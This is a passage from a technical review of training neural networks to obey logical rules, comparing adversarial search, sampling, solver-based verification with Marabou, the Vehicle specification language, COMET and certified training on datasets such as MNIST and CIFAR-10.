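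To train a network, their algorithm draws M random changes for each image and adjusts a loss threshold, α, in T small steps. It then updates the weights using only the changed images whose loss exceeds α. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 93.82 percent of unchanged images correctly, almost as many as with ordinary training. For 88.55 percent of images, it classified the image correctly under at least 99 percent of random changes, nearly six percentage points more than the best competing method.

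When an adversary searched for violations, however, the same network classified only 0.71 percent of images correctly. The method allows rare violations by design, and the adversary looks for them. Robey and colleagues report that a smaller ρ improves accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy on unchanged images. But the estimated penalty cannot exceed the largest loss among the M samples. If violations fill a ten-thousandth of the allowed set, 20 samples will include one only 0.2 percent of the time, whatever ρ is.

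Robey and colleagues also explain why tolerating a few violations can cost so little accuracy. They consider two classes of points in d dimensions, each following a bell-shaped distribution, with a flat boundary between them. An adversary that may move a point by a distance ε can move it straight towards the boundary. A random move within the same distance goes mostly sideways. In high dimensions, only a fraction ρ of random moves gets closer to the boundary by more than about

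$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{d}}\, \Phi^{-1}(1 - \rho)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For d = 784 and ρ = 0.01, this is 0.083ε. A classifier that only has to withstand 99 percent of random moves needs a margin about one twelfth as large as one that has to withstand an adversary. The cost in accuracy shrinks as d grows, but so does the protection against anyone who chooses the direction on purpose.

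In a second theorem, Robey and colleagues construct a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs more training examples than ordinary learning, while learning with a tolerated fraction does not. Because they built the family for the proof, the theorem shows that such a gap can occur but not how large it is for neural networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates these results and again calls adversarial training overly conservative, which is true only where nobody is searching for failures.

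### Counting passes through the network

A search takes time mainly because it runs the network repeatedly. One pass computes the network's outputs and gradients on one batch. Ordinary training uses one pass per weight update. A penalty at random points uses two, one for the data loss and one for the violation loss. A search with K steps adds K passes, for a total of K + 2.

Fischer and colleagues report that DL2 makes an epoch take roughly twice as long for rules on training images, and roughly ten times as long for rules that need a search. Their published times, in seconds per epoch, agree fairly well with the pass count:

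| Searched rule | Dataset | K + 2 | Without rule | With rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | MNIST | 52 | 14.2 | 866.2 | 61 |
| Robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 52 | 13.9 | 533.4 | 38 |
| Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 9 | 40.8 | 418.6 | 10 |
| Lipschitz | MNIST | 52 | 12.2 | 67.8 | 5.6 |
| Lipschitz | Fashion-MNIST | 52 | 7.6 | 401.4 | 53 |
| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 40.0 | 287.6 | 7.2 |
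| Class similarity | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 39.9 | 423.8 | 11 |
| Segment | MNIST | 7 | 15.2 | 101.6 | 6.7 |
| Segment | Fashion-MNIST | 7 | 13.5 | 30.6 | 2.3 |

In seven of the nine rows, the ratio is within about 30 percent of K + 2. The clearest exception is the Lipschitz rule on MNIST, whose time fits a search of five steps much better than the 50 steps that Fischer and colleagues list. The ratios are rough, since the times without a rule vary between 7 and 15 seconds for the same network on the two simpler datasets. For rules on training images, the ratio is between 1.6 and 2.5.

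The overall figure of ten therefore applies to the CIFAR-10 experiments, which used at most ten search steps. With 50 steps, training usually took about 40 to 60 times as long. For the robustness rule on MNIST, 200 epochs took about 48 hours instead of 47 minutes.

Choosing the penalty weight λ takes repeated training runs, which multiplies the computation. In their 2023 comparison of logics, Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 values of λ and called this approach too computationally demanding for real applications. Shorter trial runs did not reliably predict the best value. With 15 full runs, a sampled penalty takes 30 times as many passes as a single ordinary run, and a ten-step search takes 180 times as many. A search also adds settings to tune. Minervini and colleagues tried two values each for the number of search steps and the number of updates between searches, which made their grid of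 settings four times as large.

### Searching instead of grounding

For knowledge graphs, a search can take much less computation than checking every grounding. Transitivity has 69 trillion groundings in WN18, and checking each of them once, at a million per second, would take more than two years. The time for a search over free vectors does not depend on the size of the database. Random groundings also take little computation, but each covers a tiny part of the total.

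Exact formulas remove the search, and training with them on the artificial databases took about a fifth as long as training with the search. The number of passes explains only part of this speedup. The search used one step for every ten updates, so it should have only about doubled the training time, even if evaluating the rule takes as long as evaluating the data. The rest may come from fixed software overhead, which matters a great deal with 135 training facts, so the speedup could be smaller on a real database.

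### Equal computing time

None of these training experiments compares searching with sampling at equal computing time. Robey and colleagues, for example, trained every method for the same number of epochs on each dataset. Their ten-step search used 11 passes for each update, ten to search for the changed images and one to train on only those images, while training on random changes used one pass. A fairer control would have trained on 11 random changes of each image, or on the worst of the 11.

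On images, the extra samples would probably not make sampling as effective as search. In the example with 784 pixels, the largest of 11 random changes averages about 3 percent of the maximum. The extra samples could help considerably with rules that a network breaks more often, since 11 samples have an even chance of including a violation once violations fill about 6 percent of the allowed set. Minervini and Riedel's sentence networks broke the contradiction rule more often than this at the start of regularization, so sampling with equal compute might have worked as well as search for at least part of their training.

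### Cheaper searches

The simplest way to save time is to take fewer steps. A one-step search needs 3 passes, compared with 12 for a ten-step search, but its results are unpredictable. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, one-step training achieved most of the benefit on CIFAR-10, with 43.50 percent of images classified correctly under attack, compared with 47.07 percent for ten-step training. On MNIST it failed, with 19.34 percent correct compared with 94.45 percent. On SVHN, the one-step network was more accurate on randomly changed images than on unchanged ones, which also suggests a problem with the training. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, one-step training failed completely on CIFAR-10 too.

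One explanation is that a single step relies on the slope at the starting image. A network can lower its training loss by changing this slope so that the step misses the worst violations, which remain elsewhere in the box. A one-step test will not detect the problem, so anyone training with a short search should regularly test the network with a longer one.

Reusing the result of a search also reduces computation. Running ten search steps once every ten updates, rather than before each one, lowers the average from 12 passes per update to 3, but the later updates then train on outdated violations.

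The calculation that gives the gradient for the weights can also give the gradient for the inputs with little extra computation, so a training procedure could go through the same batch several times, changing the weights and the inputs together each time. This needs no separate search passes, but each change to the inputs is based on slightly outdated weights, and the network sees fewer different batches in the same time.

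A learned adversary replaces the search steps with a second network that proposes a violation in one pass. This saves time only if training the second network takes less time than the search it replaces. The adversary may also keep proposing one kind of violation and miss the others. A low violation loss would then be weak evidence about violations elsewhere in the allowed set.

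## Formal verification of the trained networks

An adversary tests only some of the allowed inputs, so it can miss a violation. A verifier can determine whether one exists because it analyzes the whole set at once. Flinkow and colleagues use the verifier Marabou, which takes a trained network, a box of inputs and a rule. Marabou either proves that the network obeys the rule throughout the box or produces an input for which the network breaks it. If Marabou reaches its time limit first, the case stays undecided.

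### Splitting a network into linear pieces

The networks in these experiments consist of ReLU units. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, describe the usual way to write a unit with sum y and output z for a solver:

$$y > 0 \Rightarrow z = y, \qquad y \le 0 \Rightarrow z = 0$$

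Everything else in the network is linear, so once the solver fixes which units are on and which are off, the output is a linear function of the input. Finding its largest value is then a routine calculation.

A network with two units and one input x between 0 and 1 shows how this works:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x - 1) + \text{ReLU}(1 - 4x)$$

Let the rule be that f(x) never exceeds 0.8. A gradient search that starts at x = 0.4 finds a slope of zero, stays where it is and reports no violation. The solver goes through four cases instead:

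| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | f(x) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | above 0.5 | 2x − 1 | 1, at x = 1 |
| off | on | below 0.25 | 1 − 4x | 1, at x = 0 |
| on | on | none | – | – |

The second and third cases each contain a counterexample. If the limit were 1.2 instead of 0.8, no case would break the rule, and the four cases together would prove that it holds.

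With n units there are up to 2ⁿ cases. Marabou avoids most of them by first calculating bounds on each unit. For example, 1 − 4x is always negative for inputs above 0.5, so the second unit is off and needs no split. Verification is still NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

### Attacks that found nothing

Flinkow and colleagues ran a first comparison of search and proof in their 2024 study. The rule was that the raw score of the correct digit must be at least 3 everywhere in a box around an MNIST image. They trained with a radius of 0.4 and gave Marabou 30 seconds for each of 500 test images. The table shows the percentage of images around which the search found no violation, followed by verified satisfaction at several radii:

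| Training | Search, 0.4 | Verified, 0.1 | Verified, 0.2 | Verified, 0.3 | Verified, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 79.68 | 49.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| DL2 | 100 | 99.80 | 92.98 | 55.29 | 20.51 |
| Fuzzy logic | 100 | 99.80 | 92.70 | 52.16 | 9.22 |

The verified percentages leave out images on which Marabou timed out. At radius 0.4, it proved the rule for 73 images with the DL2 network, found counterexamples for 283 and left 144 undecided. The attack had found no violations, so it missed them near more than half of the images. For the network trained without a rule, Marabou found counterexamples for all 500 images, while the attack had succeeded on only about a fifth of the test set.

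The search probably failed mainly because the loss is flat, although Flinkow and colleagues point out that poorly chosen settings can also make a search fail. Their search maximizes the loss of the rule, which is flat for both logics wherever the raw score is above 3, so it succeeds only if a random starting point already breaks the rule. The results for the network without a rule fit this explanation. That network satisfied the rule at 90.88 percent of random points and 79.68 percent of searched points, which is a small difference for a search with many restarts.

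### Quantitative Linear Logic under three checks

The 2026 study of Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) repeats the comparison with a better search. Flinkow and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a new set of 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. Three of their rules are the following:

- In classification robustness, the correct class keeps the highest raw score everywhere in the box. The radius is 0.2.
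- In the clothing/footwear rule, the correct class of a garment scores at least as high as every kind of footwear, and the reverse holds for footwear. The radius is 0.1.
- In the dice rule, the network predicts exactly one face from each pair of opposite faces, since a viewer can never see both. The radius is 4/255.

The networks are small, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels and two fully connected layers. Flinkow and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs with five random seeds, using the same settings for every logic.

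Each network then went through three checks. The first was a gradient search that followed the loss of the logic used in training. The second search used QLL's loss, which has a slope even where the rule holds, for every network. In the third check, Marabou examined a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The table gives average percentages and, for the proved cases, the standard deviation across runs. The disproved share is 100% minus the proved and undecided shares.

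| Rule | Training | Prediction accuracy | No violation, own search | No violation, QLL search | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, MNIST | no rule | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 63.2 | 26.4 |
| | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| | STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 96.0 | 4.0 |
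| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST | no rule | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 79.2 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 32.4 | 36.6 |
| | STL | 87.0 | 99.8 | 58.3 | 28.4 ± 16.0 | 37.2 | 34.4 |
| | QLL | 84.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Exactly one face, dice | no rule | 83.8 | – | 25.6 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 88.2 | 5.6 |
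| | DL2 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 90.3 | 6.5 |
| | STL | 82.9 | 41.8 | 44.7 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 85.0 | 4.4 |
| | QLL | 82.5 | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 79.4 | 5.9 |

Networks trained with QLL have the highest verified satisfaction for all three rules, and their prediction accuracy is 1.3 to 3 points lower than that of networks trained without a rule. For classification robustness on Fashion-MNIST, Marabou verified 23.2 ± 9.6 percent of cases with QLL and none with DL2, STL or the fuzzy logics.

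The first check was misleading for the fuzzy logics. The search found no violation around 94.7 percent of the MNIST images when it used Gödel's own loss, but it found one around almost every image when it used QLL's loss. The three other fuzzy logics gave nearly the same results, and Marabou could not prove robustness around a single image for any of the four. On this rule, training with a fuzzy logic was hardly better than training without one.

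### Violations or timeouts

Flinkow and colleagues conclude that search results typically far overstate verified satisfaction. But part of the gap comes from Marabou's time limit, not from violations that the search missed. For the QLL networks on MNIST, the search found a violation for 32 percent of the images, and Marabou disproved the rule for 24 percent. Marabou's results therefore don't suggest that the search missed many violations, and the true share of robust images is probably between 46 and 68 percent. These comparisons are approximate because the search covered the whole test set and Marabou only a subset.

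On the dice, even the better search missed many violations. For the QLL networks, it found counterexamples for about half of the photographs, while Marabou found them for 79 percent. Gradient search with a well-behaved loss can thus come close to the true violation rate for one rule and fall far short of it for another, and it is hard to tell which without a solver.

### Large differences between runs

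Verified satisfaction varied widely between networks trained identically except for the random seed, with a mean of 46.0 percent and a standard deviation of 23.2. Satisfaction under attack varied much less, at 67.8 ± 4.0 percent. The runs therefore seem to have produced networks of similar robustness, some of which were much harder to verify than others. The wide variation in the undecided share, 30.0 ± 28.8 percent, also supports this interpretation. At half the training radius, the undecided share fell to 0.8 percent and verified satisfaction was 88.2 ± 2.7 percent.

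DL2's result of 10.4 ± 21.6 percent is even more uneven. Since the percentages cannot be negative, one of the five runs must have reached about 49 percent, slightly above QLL's average, and the others must have been close to zero. The two means differ by 35.6 points, or about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that QLL is better, but not conclusive with five runs each. For the clothing/footwear rule, the difference is almost eight standard errors.

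### Where the improvement comes from

A fourth rule isolates the effect of clipping the comparison at zero, as DL2 does. It requires only that the raw score of the correct class stay above a threshold. Because the rule has no "and" or "or", STL and QLL translate it into the same loss, which uses the signed difference between the score and the threshold. Both reached 93.4 percent verified satisfaction on MNIST and 99.0 percent on Fashion-MNIST, while DL2 reached 24.2 and 15.2 percent. The signed difference alone therefore raised verified satisfaction by about 69 percentage points on MNIST and 84 on Fashion-MNIST.

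This comparison may be unfair to DL2 because the adversary, as in the 2024 study, maximized the rule's loss, which is flat wherever the DL2 network obeys the rule. A fairer test would use the adversary that Fischer and colleagues designed for DL2, which lowers the loss of the negated rule.

The tie on the threshold rule also contradicts the claim by Flinkow and colleagues that QLL is substantially better on every rule they tested. STL and QLL nearly tied again on a simpler dice rule, that the network must not predict both faces of an opposite pair. At their best settings, STL reached 82.4 percent verified satisfaction and QLL 82.9 percent, up from 12.4 percent without a rule.

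For classification robustness, the choice of "and" does matter, since STL has signed comparisons too and still verified nothing. Writing out QLL's loss for this rule suggests why it works. If y_i are the raw scores and c is the correct class, the rule as printed compares y_c with every score, including itself, and the log-sum-exp gives

$$\tfrac{1}{p} \log \sum_i e^{p(y_i - y_c)}$$

At p = 1 this is exactly cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Penalizing it at the worst point in the box is ordinary adversarial training, with the loss on unchanged images added. The experiment used p = 5, which gives the strongest competing class more weight but keeps the same form. Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL with networks trained without an adversary, but not with ordinary adversarial training. Their robustness results may therefore show mainly that adversarial training works better with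 cross-entropy than with the losses from the other logics. The clothing/footwear result is better evidence for QLL as a language for rules, because no standard loss covers that rule.

### One specification for training and proof

Slusarz and colleagues call the cycle of training, verifying and retraining "continuous verification". The cycle works only if the training loss and the verifier refer to the same rule, which is hard to ensure. A system with a neural component usually needs a machine learning library, a solver such as Marabou, and a proof assistant for the ordinary software around the network, each with its own input format. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) note that developers usually write the rule three times and rely on an informal judgement that the versions agree. The Vehicle language lets developers write the rule once, and a compiler produces the version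 for each tool.

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated car in a crosswind. The road is 6 meters wide, the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the center of the road with an error of at most 0.25 meters. A small network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

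Neither a proof assistant nor a neural network solver can easily do this alone, so Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof. In the proof assistant Agda, they show by induction over time that the car stays on the road if the controller obeys one rule:

$$|x| \le 3.25 \;\text{ and }\; |y| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |\,\text{output} + 2x - y\,| < 1.25$$

With a current reading of 1 and a previous reading of 0.5, for example, the output must lie between −2.75 and −0.25, which steers the car back towards the center. Marabou proves that the trained network obeys this rule. The rule is in meters, but the network's inputs are scaled to (x + 4)/8, so the limit of 3.25 becomes 0.90625. A mistake in this conversion would make the solver prove a different rule from the one the induction needs. Vehicle derives the scaled version from the rule in meters and passes the verified result back to Agda.

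The published experiments do not yet test the full loop. In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues used Vehicle only to send rules to Marabou and produced the training loss with separate code. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues noted that Vehicle's own training method was not final. The 2026 study uses the same formula for training and verification but reports only a single pass from training to verification, so it does not show how many rounds of retraining a network needs or whether repairing one region breaks the rule in another.

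### Exact counterexamples from a solver

A solver can also replace the gradient search during training. Sivaraman and colleagues built COMET, which does this for monotonicity rules, such as that a higher salary must never lower the loan amount, all else being equal. They encode the network and the negation of the rule as constraints, and the solver either returns two inputs that break the rule or proves that no such pair exists. An extension of the method finds the pair with the largest violation, whereas gradient search can only approach that maximum from below.

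Training alternates between fitting the network to the labelled data and searching for counterexamples at the training points to add to the data for the next round. Sivaraman and colleagues report that this improves predictions, and that the complete tool outperforms two kinds of network with built-in monotonicity on four datasets.

Training on counterexamples does not guarantee that the final network is monotonic, so COMET also corrects each prediction when the user requests it. Suppose a network values a house with two rooms at $250,000 and the same house with three rooms at $230,000. For the house with three rooms, the solver searches all versions with three rooms or fewer and returns the highest value, $250,000. The corrected predictions are always monotonic, because adding a room only enlarges the set that the solver searches, which cannot lower the maximum.

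The correction had little effect on accuracy. For fuel consumption, where up to half of the examples had counterexamples, the mean squared error changed from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, depending on which features had to be monotonic. Accuracy stayed at 0.85 on one classification task and 0.84 on another. The guarantee holds everywhere in the input range, not just near test points, but the solver has to run for every prediction.

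COMET searches from given points because searching the whole input range takes the solver too long. On the fuel data, the search took a few seconds with one input fixed, but finding the worst pair anywhere in the input range took 48.29 minutes for a single feature. At that speed, running that search before each of a thousand training steps would take more than a month, even though the dataset and network are small.

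### Penalizing an upper bound

Certified training avoids both the search and the solver. It calculates a number that the worst violation cannot exceed and trains the network to lower it. The small network f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 4x) shows how this differs from a gradient search. For x between 0 and 1, each unit outputs at most 1, so f(x) is at most 2. This simple bound ignores the fact that the two units never reach 1 at the same input, and the true maximum is 1. If the rule is that f(x) may not exceed 0.8, the worst violation and its bounds are:

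| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Violation found by gradient search from x = 0.4 | 0 |
| True worst violation | 0.2 |
| Upper bound | 1.2 |

Here, a penalty on the search result has no effect even though the network breaks the rule. Penalizing the upper bound instead has an effect whenever the network breaks the rule, and a penalty of zero proves that the rule holds throughout the box. The bound of Demeester and colleagues for link predictors works on the same principle.

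If the limit is 1.2, the network obeys the rule, but the upper bound on its violation is still 0.8, so training keeps changing weights that don't need correcting. This can reduce accuracy, and the problem tends to get worse in deeper networks because each layer's bounds build on the loose bounds of the layer before. Splitting the box into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. With one cut at x = 0.5, one unit is off in each half, and both halves get the exact maximum of 1. But every cut adds computation, as it does in a solver.

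Certified training could work with many logical rules. DL2's loss for "and" and "or" never falls when the violation of one part grows, so upper bounds on the separate comparisons also give an upper bound on the whole loss. This does not hold for the STL operation, which can fall as a violation grows. Flinkow and colleagues proposed combining certified training with logical rules in 2024 and 2025, but they still trained their 2026 networks against a gradient search. Their results therefore cannot show whether training on an upper bound would raise verified satisfaction, or how much it would reduce accuracy.

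### Network size, time and the regions covered

Daggitt and colleagues report that specialized solvers can verify some properties of networks with up to millions of neurons, while proof assistants alone can handle a few hundred. The networks trained on logical rules are much smaller than the largest of these. Flinkow and colleagues chose Marabou because it accepts a wider range of rules than some other solvers, and they kept their networks compact to make verification feasible. They describe their 2026 experiments as purely demonstrative, but verification still took 211 hours, compared with 89 hours for training. At 30 seconds per image, checking all 10,000 MNIST test images could take up to 83 hours per network.

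The tools also could not verify some rules. In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues could not verify the rule that the output must stay stable within a box, because that rule compares the network's outputs on two inputs. Marabou also did not support the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities. Both limitations apply to the rule that contradiction is symmetric, because it compares the probabilities for two sentence pairs.

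For images, each proof covers only the box around one test image. The verified satisfaction of 46 percent is an estimate of how often a proof would succeed for similar images, but it guarantees nothing about any new image. A user could run the solver on a new image, but classification robustness refers to the correct label, which the user doesn't know. The solver could then prove only that the network's answer stays the same throughout the box, and that answer may be wrong.

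The car controller's rule covers every pair of readings between −3.25 and 3.25, including pairs far from any training example. An engineer can describe all the relevant situations with a few limits because the inputs are two physical distances. Nobody has a comparable description of all photographs of shoes, so verification for such inputs still depends in practice on chosen examples.
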